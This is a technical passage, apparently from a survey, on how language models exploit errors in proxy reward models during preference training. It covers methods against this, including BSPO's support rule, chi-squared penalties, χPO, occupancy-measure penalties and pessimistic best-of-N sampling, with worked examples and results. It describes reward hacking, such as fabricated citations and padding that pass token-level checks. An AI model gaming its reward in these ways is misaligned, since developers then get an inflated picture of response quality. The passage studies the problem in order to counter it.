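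Mao and colleagues propose giving every action outside the support of the data the lowest possible value and leaving every other value unchanged. They tested this on 10,000 random moves in a small maze, from which they had deleted all rightward moves in one corner. Ordinary training overestimated the value of the missing moves and performed poorly. CQL avoided the overestimates but never settled on a good route. The support rule found the best route that the remaining moves allowed, although the best route in the maze used deleted moves.

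On D4RL, a standard set of simulated control tasks, their method scored 103.5 on a hopping robot with medium-quality data, compared with 59.4 for BCQ and 53.0 for CQL. On a walking robot with expert data, all three scored between 106 and 110. The support rule therefore helped most where the log contained many poor actions. Researchers are still working on CQL's excess caution. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces it by updating values over several recorded steps at a time.

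### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai and colleagues apply the same rule to language models in Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). They took the idea from offline reinforcement learning work, including *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which constrains the policy itself to supported actions. In BSPO, a state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, an action $a$ is the next token, and the next state $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ appended. The policy generates new responses during training, so BSPO is offline only in that the preference labels are fixed.

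The method first needs an estimate of which tokens the data support. An ordinary reward model replaces the language model's output layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers on the same network and train them together:

$$\mathcal L(\hat r)\;-\;0.01\;\mathbb E\big[\log\hat\mu(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second trains the network to predict each token $a_t$ of the responses in the preference dataset, so $\hat\mu$ estimates the data distribution one token at a time. The extra task hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on test pairs. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* reports that a similar two-headed design improved accuracy outside the training distribution and reduced overoptimisation, so the extra task may also help on unfamiliar text.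 Dai and colleagues gave their baselines the same kind of reward model, so this benefit alone cannot explain BSPO's advantage over those baselines.

The second step changes how training computes the value of a token. The Bellman operator is the standard update, which sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. BSPO uses this version:

$$(\mathcal T^{\pi}_{\mu}Q)(s,a)=\begin{cases}\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if }\mu(a\mid s)>0,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

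Here $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value any response could have. The reward $\hat r(s,a)$ is zero until the last token, when the reward model scores the whole response.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that at some point in a response the policy writes a supported token with probability 0.9, which leads to a proxy reward of 2. Otherwise it writes an unsupported token, which leads to text that the reward model overrates at 6. The value of the text so far is $0.9\times2+0.1\times6=2.4$. The unsupported token is 3.6 above this value and the supported one is 0.4 below, so training makes the unsupported token more common. If the unsupported token's value is replaced with $Q_{\min}=-15$, the value of the text so far becomes $0.9\times2-0.1\times15=0.3$. The supported token is then 1.7 above this value and the unsupported one is 15.3 below, so training makes the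 supported token more common.

The supported token's value stayed at 2, but the value of the text before it fell from 2.4 to 0.3 because the policy might still write the unsupported token. Once the policy stops writing that token, the value of the preceding text rises to 2, which is the correct proxy value.

### What the theorems assume

Dai and colleagues prove that applying the operator repeatedly converges to a single set of values, which never exceed the ordinary ones. If a policy writes only supported tokens, the two sets of values are equal on every supported token. Dai and colleagues also prove that the policy improves at each step until it reaches the best supported policy. Mao and colleagues had proved nearly the same results for control tasks with finitely many states and actions.

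The proofs assume that training uses the exact $\mu$ and exact values, and that it can set the policy freely in every state. The proof of step-by-step improvement also assumes that the policy reaches every state with positive probability. This conflicts with the proof's update, which always picks the highest-valued token, so the resulting policy produces only one response per prompt and never reaches most of the possible texts.

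A more important limit is that "best" in these theorems means the highest proxy reward, so the theorems would hold even if the reward model had learned nothing useful. The argument for higher true quality depends on the separate claim that the reward model is accurate on supported responses.

Support is also a yes-or-no condition, so it does not distinguish a response with two ratings from one with 400. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C all had ratings, so all three would pass the test. The rule would then choose C for its mean of 0.95, which came from two ratings. Excluding unsupported responses addresses extrapolation but not chance errors.

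Dai and colleagues ran a different algorithm from the one in the proofs. It uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a second network that predicts the value of a partial response. When the last token of the partial response is unsupported, the target for this network is −15. Values from −10 to −25 gave similar training curves. The pseudo-code combines the support rule with the usual KL penalty.

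The pseudo-code weakens the penalty because it estimates a token's value partly from the predicted value of the text just after it and partly from what happens later, including the proxy reward for the finished response. PPO implementations often give the later part a weight of 0.95, so the −15 after a lone unsupported token counts for only 5% of the estimate. In the example above, the unsupported token would get $0.05\times(-15)+0.95\times6-0.3$, or about 4.7, and training would still reinforce it. The penalty grows when unsupported tokens come in a row, and about seven of them would make the estimate negative. BSPO kept unsupported tokens rare in the experiments, but the theorems do not fully explain why.

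### The experiments

Dai and colleagues trained a gold reward model from Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 pairs. On these they trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. They compared BSPO with five baselines:

- PPO without a KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near the level at which the gold reward had begun to fall in trial runs
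- two ensemble methods that combine four reward models, one by taking the lowest score and the other by penalising disagreement

BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward was still rising with the proxy reward when training ended. Most of the baselines overoptimised. Plain PPO and the disagreement penalty also drove responses towards the maximum length, while BSPO kept them moderate without explicit length control. BSPO's gold reward continued to rise at KL divergences where PPO with a KL penalty had begun to fail.

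The case for the mechanism depends on whether token support predicts the reward model's errors. In the run described earlier, the reward model agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time on supported responses and 58.10% on unsupported ones. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%. Agreement was higher on supported responses in all three runs, but the gap ranged from about 9 to 18 percentage points.

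Part of the gap may have other causes. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so they came disproportionately from policies that had already moved far from where they started. Longer responses also have more chances to include an unsupported token. Comparing responses of equal length from the same stage of training would separate these effects from the effect of support.

The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as the traditional methods overoptimised, but stayed low under BSPO. BSPO penalises exactly those tokens, so the low count confirms that the penalty worked. The gold reward is better evidence that removing them improved the responses.

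Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on the original preference labels and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained policy won against the initial Alpaca-7B.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
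| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

After 158 steps, BSPO won 63.1% of comparisons against PPO and 56.8% against the ensemble method. The gains are moderate, but this test does not depend on a gold model that also labeled the proxy's training data.

In another comparison, BSPO beat DPO 73.7% of the time and a DPO variant with an added imitation term 70.3% of the time. Dai and colleagues attribute this mainly to reinforcement learning in general, which tries out new responses while DPO does not. But DPO beat plain PPO 62.3% of the time, so trying out new responses helped only when something kept the policy from exploiting the reward model.

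### Choosing a threshold

A language model computes next-token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, so applying the condition $\hat\mu(a\mid s)>0$ literally would never exclude any token. BSPO therefore treats a token as unsupported when its estimated probability is at or below $10^{-4}$.

Dai and colleagues tried thresholds from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$. The three middle values, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, prevented overoptimisation, and the two extremes gave slower improvement. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold excluded good tokens and the lowest let bad tokens through. The working range spans a factor of 100, which is fairly wide, but the threshold still has to be tuned, and they tuned it by watching the gold reward.

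Small error rates per token add up over a response. If 0.1% of the tokens in ordinary text fall below the threshold, and these cases are independent, about 18% of 200-token responses will contain at least one such token. The right threshold also varies with position, but a fixed threshold applies the same cutoff everywhere. After "the capital of France is", hardly any token other than the answer is plausible, while thousands of tokens could begin a character's name in a story.

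Mao and colleagues had warned against this approach, arguing that comparing a probability with a threshold requires a very precise estimate, and that precision is hardest to get for actions missing from the data. Their own method needs the estimated probability only for recorded actions, whereas BSPO needs it for every token the policy generates, including the strange text that reward hacking produces. Dai and colleagues rely on pretraining to make the estimate good enough, since a language model is pretrained on far more text than the preference dataset contains.

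### Supported tokens in an unsupported response

With an exact $\mu$ and a threshold of zero, supported tokens cannot form an unsupported response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it:

$$\mu(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\mu(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If every factor is positive, so is the product. The equivalence fails in practice because a real dataset contains very few of the possible responses. After the first few words, most partial responses occur only once or not at all, so counting occurrences would support little beyond the recorded responses. The estimate $\hat\mu$ generalises from those responses to new text, and it can accept a response that, taken as a whole, is unlike any of them.

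A fabricated citation can pass the test at every token, even though the cited paper does not exist and no rater has compared such a reference with a real one. After a plausible surname, a comma and a year are likely next tokens, and so are the words of a plausible title. Padding can pass in the same way, because one more sentence of explanation is usually a likely continuation. The reward model scores the whole response, so it can be wrong about a combination of tokens even when each token is likely.

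Support is also a much weaker condition than coverage. Suppose each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.1 under the data distribution, well above the threshold. A policy that always writes this response has a coverage coefficient of at least $1/0.1^{100}$, or $10^{100}$. The support rule allows this policy, but a guarantee based on density ratios would be too loose to be useful. This is another case of the earlier result from Zhan and colleagues that covering every step does not amount to covering whole sequences.

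The test can also reject good responses, such as a correct answer that needs a rare name or technical term the models behind the dataset never used. If those models were weak, the best answers may lie outside their support, just as the best route through the maze used deleted moves. The method is then guaranteed to find only the best response that resembles the data, and that response may be poor.

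### New prompts

BSPO checks whether a token is likely given the prompt and the text so far, but not whether the dataset contains anything like the prompt. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the reward model may be unreliable for every response to an unfamiliar prompt.

The test can fail in two ways. A pretrained model can continue almost any prompt fluently, so $\hat\mu$ may give high probabilities to ordinary answers in a field where the dataset has no comparisons. Those answers then pass the test, and the reward model scores them by extrapolation. Or $\hat\mu$ may give low probabilities to every sensible answer, so that they all receive the same minimum value and the policy gets no training signal about which is better. A separate test of the prompt might detect the first failure, but the published version of BSPO does not include one.

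Dai and colleagues list other limits. A gold model labels more consistently than people do, although BSPO still outperformed the baselines when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong. The method assumes that the reward model has learned the preferences well, so it does not protect against bias in the labels. They also tested it with only one kind of reward at a time, while some developers combine several.

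### An independent test

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used BSPO as a baseline for their own method. They tested it on summarizing online posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). A gold model compared each policy's responses with human-written references. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the policy won before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning and after BSPO.

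| Task and policy | Before | Ordinary RL | BSPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 |

BSPO improved on ordinary reinforcement learning in four of the six settings, and its 78.3% was the best result of any method for that policy. With the two larger policies on TL;DR, it scored 14 and 27 percentage points lower than ordinary reinforcement learning. On AlpacaFarm, training with BSPO still made both policies worse, but less so than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Dai and colleagues had reported steady improvement on AlpacaFarm, using a larger policy and a different gold model.

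Excluding unsupported responses may have caused the losses on TL;DR. The starting policy wrote the responses in the preference data, so the supported responses were roughly those it would already write. The support rule may have held the policy back, whereas ordinary training could go well beyond those responses and win 90% of comparisons. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. Four of the six BSPO results, including both losses on TL;DR, come from a single training run, and the larger policies also had a different judge, GPT-4.1 Nano.

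Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, so a badly tuned threshold is a less likely explanation. They also found that BSPO took 25% to 32% more time per training step than ordinary reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues had called the overhead negligible, but they compared BSPO with PPO, which already trains a value network. The ordinary method in Ono and colleagues' test has no value network and instead compares each response with the average of its group.

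## Penalising distance from the reference model

Unlike the support rule, a divergence penalty doesn't need a threshold to decide which responses to exclude. Every response stays available, but the objective falls as the policy makes a response more probable than it was under the reference model. Most preference training already includes a KL divergence penalty. How well a penalty protects against reward hacking depends on how fast it grows when a rare response becomes common, and the KL divergence grows slowly.

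### A response raised from 0.0001 to 0.5

Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in 10,000 samples. Training raises its probability to 0.5 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is then

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9999}\approx 3.9 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability:

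$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac{0.5^2}{0.0001}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.9999}-1\approx 2{,}500.$$

The response is now 5,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The KL divergence includes that ratio only through its logarithm, 8.5, while the chi-squared divergence includes the ratio itself. Some papers define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, which gives about 1,250 here.

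The difference matters when the reward model overrates the rare response. Suppose it gives all other responses the same score and this one a higher score. The table shows the response's probability under the best policy for each penalty, with a weight of $\beta=0.1$ and the halved chi-squared divergence.

| Overestimate | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 0.11% |
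| 1.5 | 99.7% | 0.16% |

When a response's reward is overestimated, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{\text{overestimate}/\beta}$ under the KL penalty, while its probability grows by a factor of about $1+\text{overestimate}/\beta$ under the chi-squared penalty. A larger $\beta$ would also make the KL penalty safer, but it would limit improvements that the data support.

### How a penalty becomes a lower bound

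A chi-squared penalty can do the work of the margins in pessimistic methods. Assume for now that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy reward on such responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much the proxy can overrate any policy:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-r^*]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\hat r-r^*)\right]\le\sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

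$C_\pi$ is a version of the earlier coverage coefficient that uses the average ratio instead of the largest. It is about 2,500 for the policy in the example, so an error of 0.1 on the reference model's responses could become an error of 5 on the policy's. For a policy that raises a response's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, $C_\pi$ is 1.33, and the same error of 0.1 could grow to at most 0.12.

The square root is never larger than $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C_\pi+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\varepsilon^2$, whatever positive value $\beta$ takes. Therefore

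$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{2}C_\pi-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty maximises a lower bound on the true reward, with one margin for the whole policy. With preference labels, the same argument applies to reward differences, with the reference model as the baseline.

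The KL divergence has a bound of its own:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-r^*]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(\hat r-r^*)/\beta}\right].$$

The KL bound's last term is also the same for every policy, but it contains the exponential of the error. Suppose the proxy is right everywhere except on the rare response, which it overrates by 1. At $\beta=0.1$, the last term is 0.0005 in the chi-squared bound and 0.12 in the KL bound. At $\beta=0.02$, these values rise to 0.0025 and 0.82, so the KL bound guarantees almost nothing.

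### Errors with heavy tails

The exponential average is infinite for every $\beta$ when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model. They also show that when the error is light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty leads to optimal policies with arbitrarily high true quality.

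The KL divergence a policy needs to exploit errors in the proxy reward depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and a policy copies the reference model except that it moves a probability of $10/t$ to responses with errors above $t$. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10. The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats at $t=10{,}000$ and about 0.00015 nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, and in both cases the policy still behaves like the reference model at least 99.9% of the time. If the chance of a large error fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats however large $t$ was.

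A chi-squared penalty resists heavier tails than a KL penalty does. In the $1/t^2$ case, the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 however large $t$ becomes. But it too would shrink towards zero if the chance of a large error fell only as $1/t^{1.5}$.

Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimisation method to search for extreme scores in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. They warn that future rewards might behave differently because heavy tails are common in real-world data. Light tails rule out the catastrophic case, but they don't make a KL penalty efficient. A reward bounded between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, yet a KL penalty can still perform badly at every weight.

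### Chi-squared preference optimisation

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) build the stronger penalty into DPO. Like DPO, their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), trains only on stored preference pairs.

DPO works because the best policy under a KL penalty reveals the reward, up to a constant, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A similar formula holds for many other divergences, but it breaks down for chi-squared alone. The best policy under that penalty can give a poor response a probability of exactly zero, and a zero does not reveal how poor the response was. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two divergences together. With $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reward becomes $\beta\phi(z)$ plus a constant, where the link function is

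$$\phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The constant cancels within each pair, just as in DPO, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, and $R$ is the largest possible reward. Clipping limits the gap to the range $[-2R, 2R]$. Outside that range the loss is flat, so the pair contributes no gradient to the policy update.

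The added $z$ lets the policy represent large reward differences without large probability ratios. Suppose $\beta=0.05$ and the policy has to represent a reward advantage of 1 over a response whose probability has not changed. DPO's logarithm requires the better response to become $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference model, while the new link function requires a factor of about 18. When a response has become much less likely than under the reference model, $z$ is close to zero and the loss behaves almost exactly like DPO's.

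Because $z$ is the ratio for a whole response, it can become very large when the response is long. The earlier ratio of 13,800 for a 100-token response would give a reward of about 690 at this $\beta$. Clipping matters most for pairs with ratios this large.

### The guarantee and its conditions

For $n$ pairs and any comparator $\pi^*$, a suitable choice of $\beta$ gives, up to a constant factor,

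$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $V$ bounds the reward gaps that the candidates can imply. The only coverage coefficient in the bound is the comparator's, so the guarantee needs only single-policy coverage. The factor $e^{2R}$ reflects the same weakness of preference labels as $\kappa$ in the earlier bound.

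The theorem assumes that the set of candidates contains the best policy under the mixed penalty, and that no candidate implies a reward gap larger than $V$ on any pair of responses. Clipping enforces a limit only on the stored pairs, whereas reward hacking usually occurs on responses outside them. Huang and colleagues note that removing all candidates with larger gaps would satisfy the second assumption but may be hard in practice. Rashidinejad and Tian later construct a small problem in which divergence penalties still fail.

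The best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coverage, which is unknown. A default value works for all comparators at once but puts $C_{\pi^*}^2$ under the square root instead of $C_{\pi^*}$.

Finally, the labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real raters may prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no reward function can produce. Huang and colleagues prove that, once such preferences are possible, data that covers one good policy is not enough for any algorithm. The policy the algorithm chooses can still lose to some alternative by a fixed margin, however large the dataset.

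### Why tuning the KL weight does not help

Huang and colleagues construct an example with two prompts to show that DPO's problem is not only due to a badly chosen $\beta$. For each prompt, the reference model writes a standard answer half of the time, each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, and a poor answer otherwise. With $n=1{,}000$ pairs, each rare answer has a probability of 0.0005.

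Suppose the standard answer to the first prompt has a reward of 0.1 and the others have 0. For the second prompt, the standard answer has a reward of 0.5, one rare answer has 1, and the other two answers have 0. The learner knows all this except which rare answer is the good one. There is about a 37% chance that no pair for the second prompt includes a rare answer. In that case, both possibilities fit the labels equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

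No method could reliably find the good rare answer in that case, but a method should at least match a policy that always writes the standard answer. The table shows how much worse than that policy the optimal policy under each penalty does, on average, when the fit favours the wrong answer.

| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Mixed chi-squared penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.245 | 0.014 |
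| 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.074 |

With a small $\beta$, the KL-penalised policy gives the overrated rare answer to the second prompt almost every time. With a large $\beta$, it hardly changes on the first prompt, where the standard answer is only slightly better. Even the best intermediate $\beta$ loses about 0.03. The mixed penalty works with a much smaller $\beta$ because the rare answer's probability grows only linearly, so the policy can learn the small difference on the first prompt without giving the wrong answer on the second. At $\beta=0.2$, the mixed penalty is more conservative than the KL penalty and does worse.

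Huang and colleagues prove that, for suitably chosen rewards, the loss under a KL penalty can shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Halving the loss may then require squaring the number of pairs, for example from a thousand to a million. Under the mixed penalty, the loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many pairs are enough to halve it. The $1/\log n$ rate is a worst case, since the loss arises only if the fit breaks a tie the wrong way.

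The example also shows how DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalised policy cuts the probability of the standard answer to the second prompt from 50% to 4%, although this answer is better than the only other one in the data. The lost probability goes to an answer that nobody compared. The mixed penalty raises the probability of the standard answer to 99%.

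### χPO and DPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the TL;DR summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three random seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
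| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual DPO setting, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one pass over the data, DPO and χPO perform equally well within the margin of error. DPO gets worse with more training and collapses at the smaller $\beta$, whereas χPO stays above 50% in all but one setting. χPO's best result is hardly better than DPO's best, so its advantage is that it is much less sensitive to its settings.

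Comparing χPO and DPO at equal $\beta$ somewhat favours χPO, because the same value imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies did stay much closer to the reference model. But even with $\beta$ at 0.005, a tenth of the usual weight, χPO beat DPO at 0.05 after two and four passes. The test covers one small model and one task, and its authors call it preliminary.

### Penalising the states a policy visits

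In control tasks, a policy can reach unusual situations through actions that look normal. Suppose a robot seldom enters a side room, and training makes it enter every time but otherwise leaves its behaviour unchanged. A penalty on the difference in actions applies only at the door. Inside the room, the robot acts as it did before, so the penalty is zero. Yet the robot now spends most of its time in a place where no one has checked the reward.

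Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead penalise the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes there. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy, and say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

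This definition gives a guarantee by much the same algebra as before. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, and let $G$ and $\hat G$ be the gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an unrelated remainder, then applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the remainder, gives

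$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\hat G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 4, a proxy gain of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. With a correlation of 0.5, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained from preferences. In the traffic task, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true aim was a short total commute. They estimated the divergence with a second network that learned to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In every environment, penalising occupancy measures gave a higher true reward than penalising actions. In some, it was hard to tune the action penalty to prevent hacking while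 still allowing real improvement. The chi-squared version was usually less sensitive to its weight than the KL version and often reached a higher true reward.

These results support the penalty, but in a different setting from the other evidence here. The policies collected new experience freely, and the reward was wrong because someone had specified it imperfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish this setting from offline learning, where the difficulty is missing data.

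For language models, the distinction between actions and states affects how to calculate the penalty. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so penalising tokens also penalises the response. With chi-squared divergence, one plus the divergence multiplies across independent tokens, so adding up token penalties can greatly understate the divergence of the response. If each of 100 independent tokens has a divergence of 0.1, the sum is 10, but the divergence of the whole response is $1.1^{100}-1$, or about 13,800.

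### Applying the penalty while sampling

A model can also exploit a reward without further training, through best-of-N sampling. A larger number of samples $N$ makes it more likely that they include a good response, but also that they include one with a badly overestimated score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the resulting loss for a single prompt. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

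$$\frac{C_{\pi^*}}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

For a coverage coefficient of 10 and an error of 0.01, the bound reaches its minimum of about 0.19 at roughly 160 samples and rises to 0.91 at 8,192. In some constructed cases the loss itself grows with $\sqrt N$, so the rise is not only a weakness of the proof.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty without training that policy. It draws $N$ responses from the reference model, scores them and finds the number $\lambda$ for which the weights

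$$w_i=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y_i)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. For example, take scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.55, so the top response has 90% of the total weight, the next has 10%, and the others have none. With $\beta=0.5$, the top response has only 42%.

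Suppose that one response in 1,000 is bad but scores 1.0, and all the others score 0.5. Best-of-N returns a bad response about 1% of the time with 10 samples, 63% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. InferenceTimePessimism with $\beta=0.1$ returns one about 0.6% of the time, roughly six times the natural rate, and this figure stays the same as $N$ grows.

For a fixed $\beta$ and enough samples, the guarantee no longer depends on $N$. With the best $\beta$, the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon$, about 0.03 in the example above, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Applying a KL penalty by accepting and rejecting samples would take far more draws, because the number grows with $e^{1/\beta}$, compared with roughly $1/\beta$ for chi-squared.

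Huang and colleagues compared the methods on questions with checkable answers, drawing about 20,000 responses per question. When they used a weak reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while its proxy score kept rising. The accuracy and proxy score of InferenceTimePessimism both rose and then levelled off. The next table gives the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single ordinary sample, with 8,192 samples per question. MATH is a set of harder problems.

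| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OASST | +4 | −12 | +10 | −20 |
| GEMMA-RM | +25 | +22 | +46 | +47 |
| LLAMA-RM | +57 | +58 | +130 | +133 |
| ARMO-RM | +53 | +64 | +91 | +102 |

Pessimism prevented harm from OASST, the smallest and weakest of the four reward models. It also reduced the gain from ARMO-RM, the largest, and on GSM8K the reduction was well outside the margin of error. Huang and colleagues note that the method can be too cautious when the reward model is already reliable.

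The table also uses the best $\beta$ for the pessimistic method but a fixed $N$ for best-of-N. With $N$ tuned as well, the two methods performed about equally. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks have right-or-wrong answers, so the best policy can spread its probability evenly over the correct ones. Theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. InferenceTimePessimism removes the need to find the right $N$ for each prompt, but the user still has to choose $\beta$.

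### Distance from the reference model and from the data

These guarantees for language models all assume that the proxy is accurate on the reference model's responses. That is reasonable if the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. If other models generated them, as with Apertus 1.5, the penalty measures distance from the wrong distribution and can be too large or too small, as two cases show.

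| | First case | Second case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Probability under the data distribution | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| Probability under the trained policy | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared divergence from the reference model | 0 | 2,500 |
| Chi-squared divergence from the data | 400 | 0.19 |

In the first case, the reference model often writes a kind of response that the dataset hardly contains, perhaps because it learned the style earlier in training. The penalty is zero even though the proxy's score for that response is mostly a guess. In the second case, the dataset contains many good responses from a stronger model that the reference model would almost never produce. The policy incurs a very large penalty for moving towards these responses, even though the dataset covers them well.

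Replacing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the data distribution in the Cauchy-Schwarz step gives the right coefficient but requires an estimate of that distribution. Dai and colleagues obtain one from a second output layer on the reward model. A chi-squared penalty would put this estimate in the denominator, where a small error in a tiny probability greatly changes the result. Fine-tuning the reference model first, as Rafailov and colleagues advise, is simpler but discards some of what the model learned in earlier training.

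Nguyen and colleagues reweight each stored pair instead of changing the penalty. Their importance-weighted version of DPO multiplies the loss on a pair by the joint probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their joint probability under the reference model. If training has cut both responses to a tenth of their original probability, the pair's weight falls to one hundredth, so it does little to push the policy further from the reference model.

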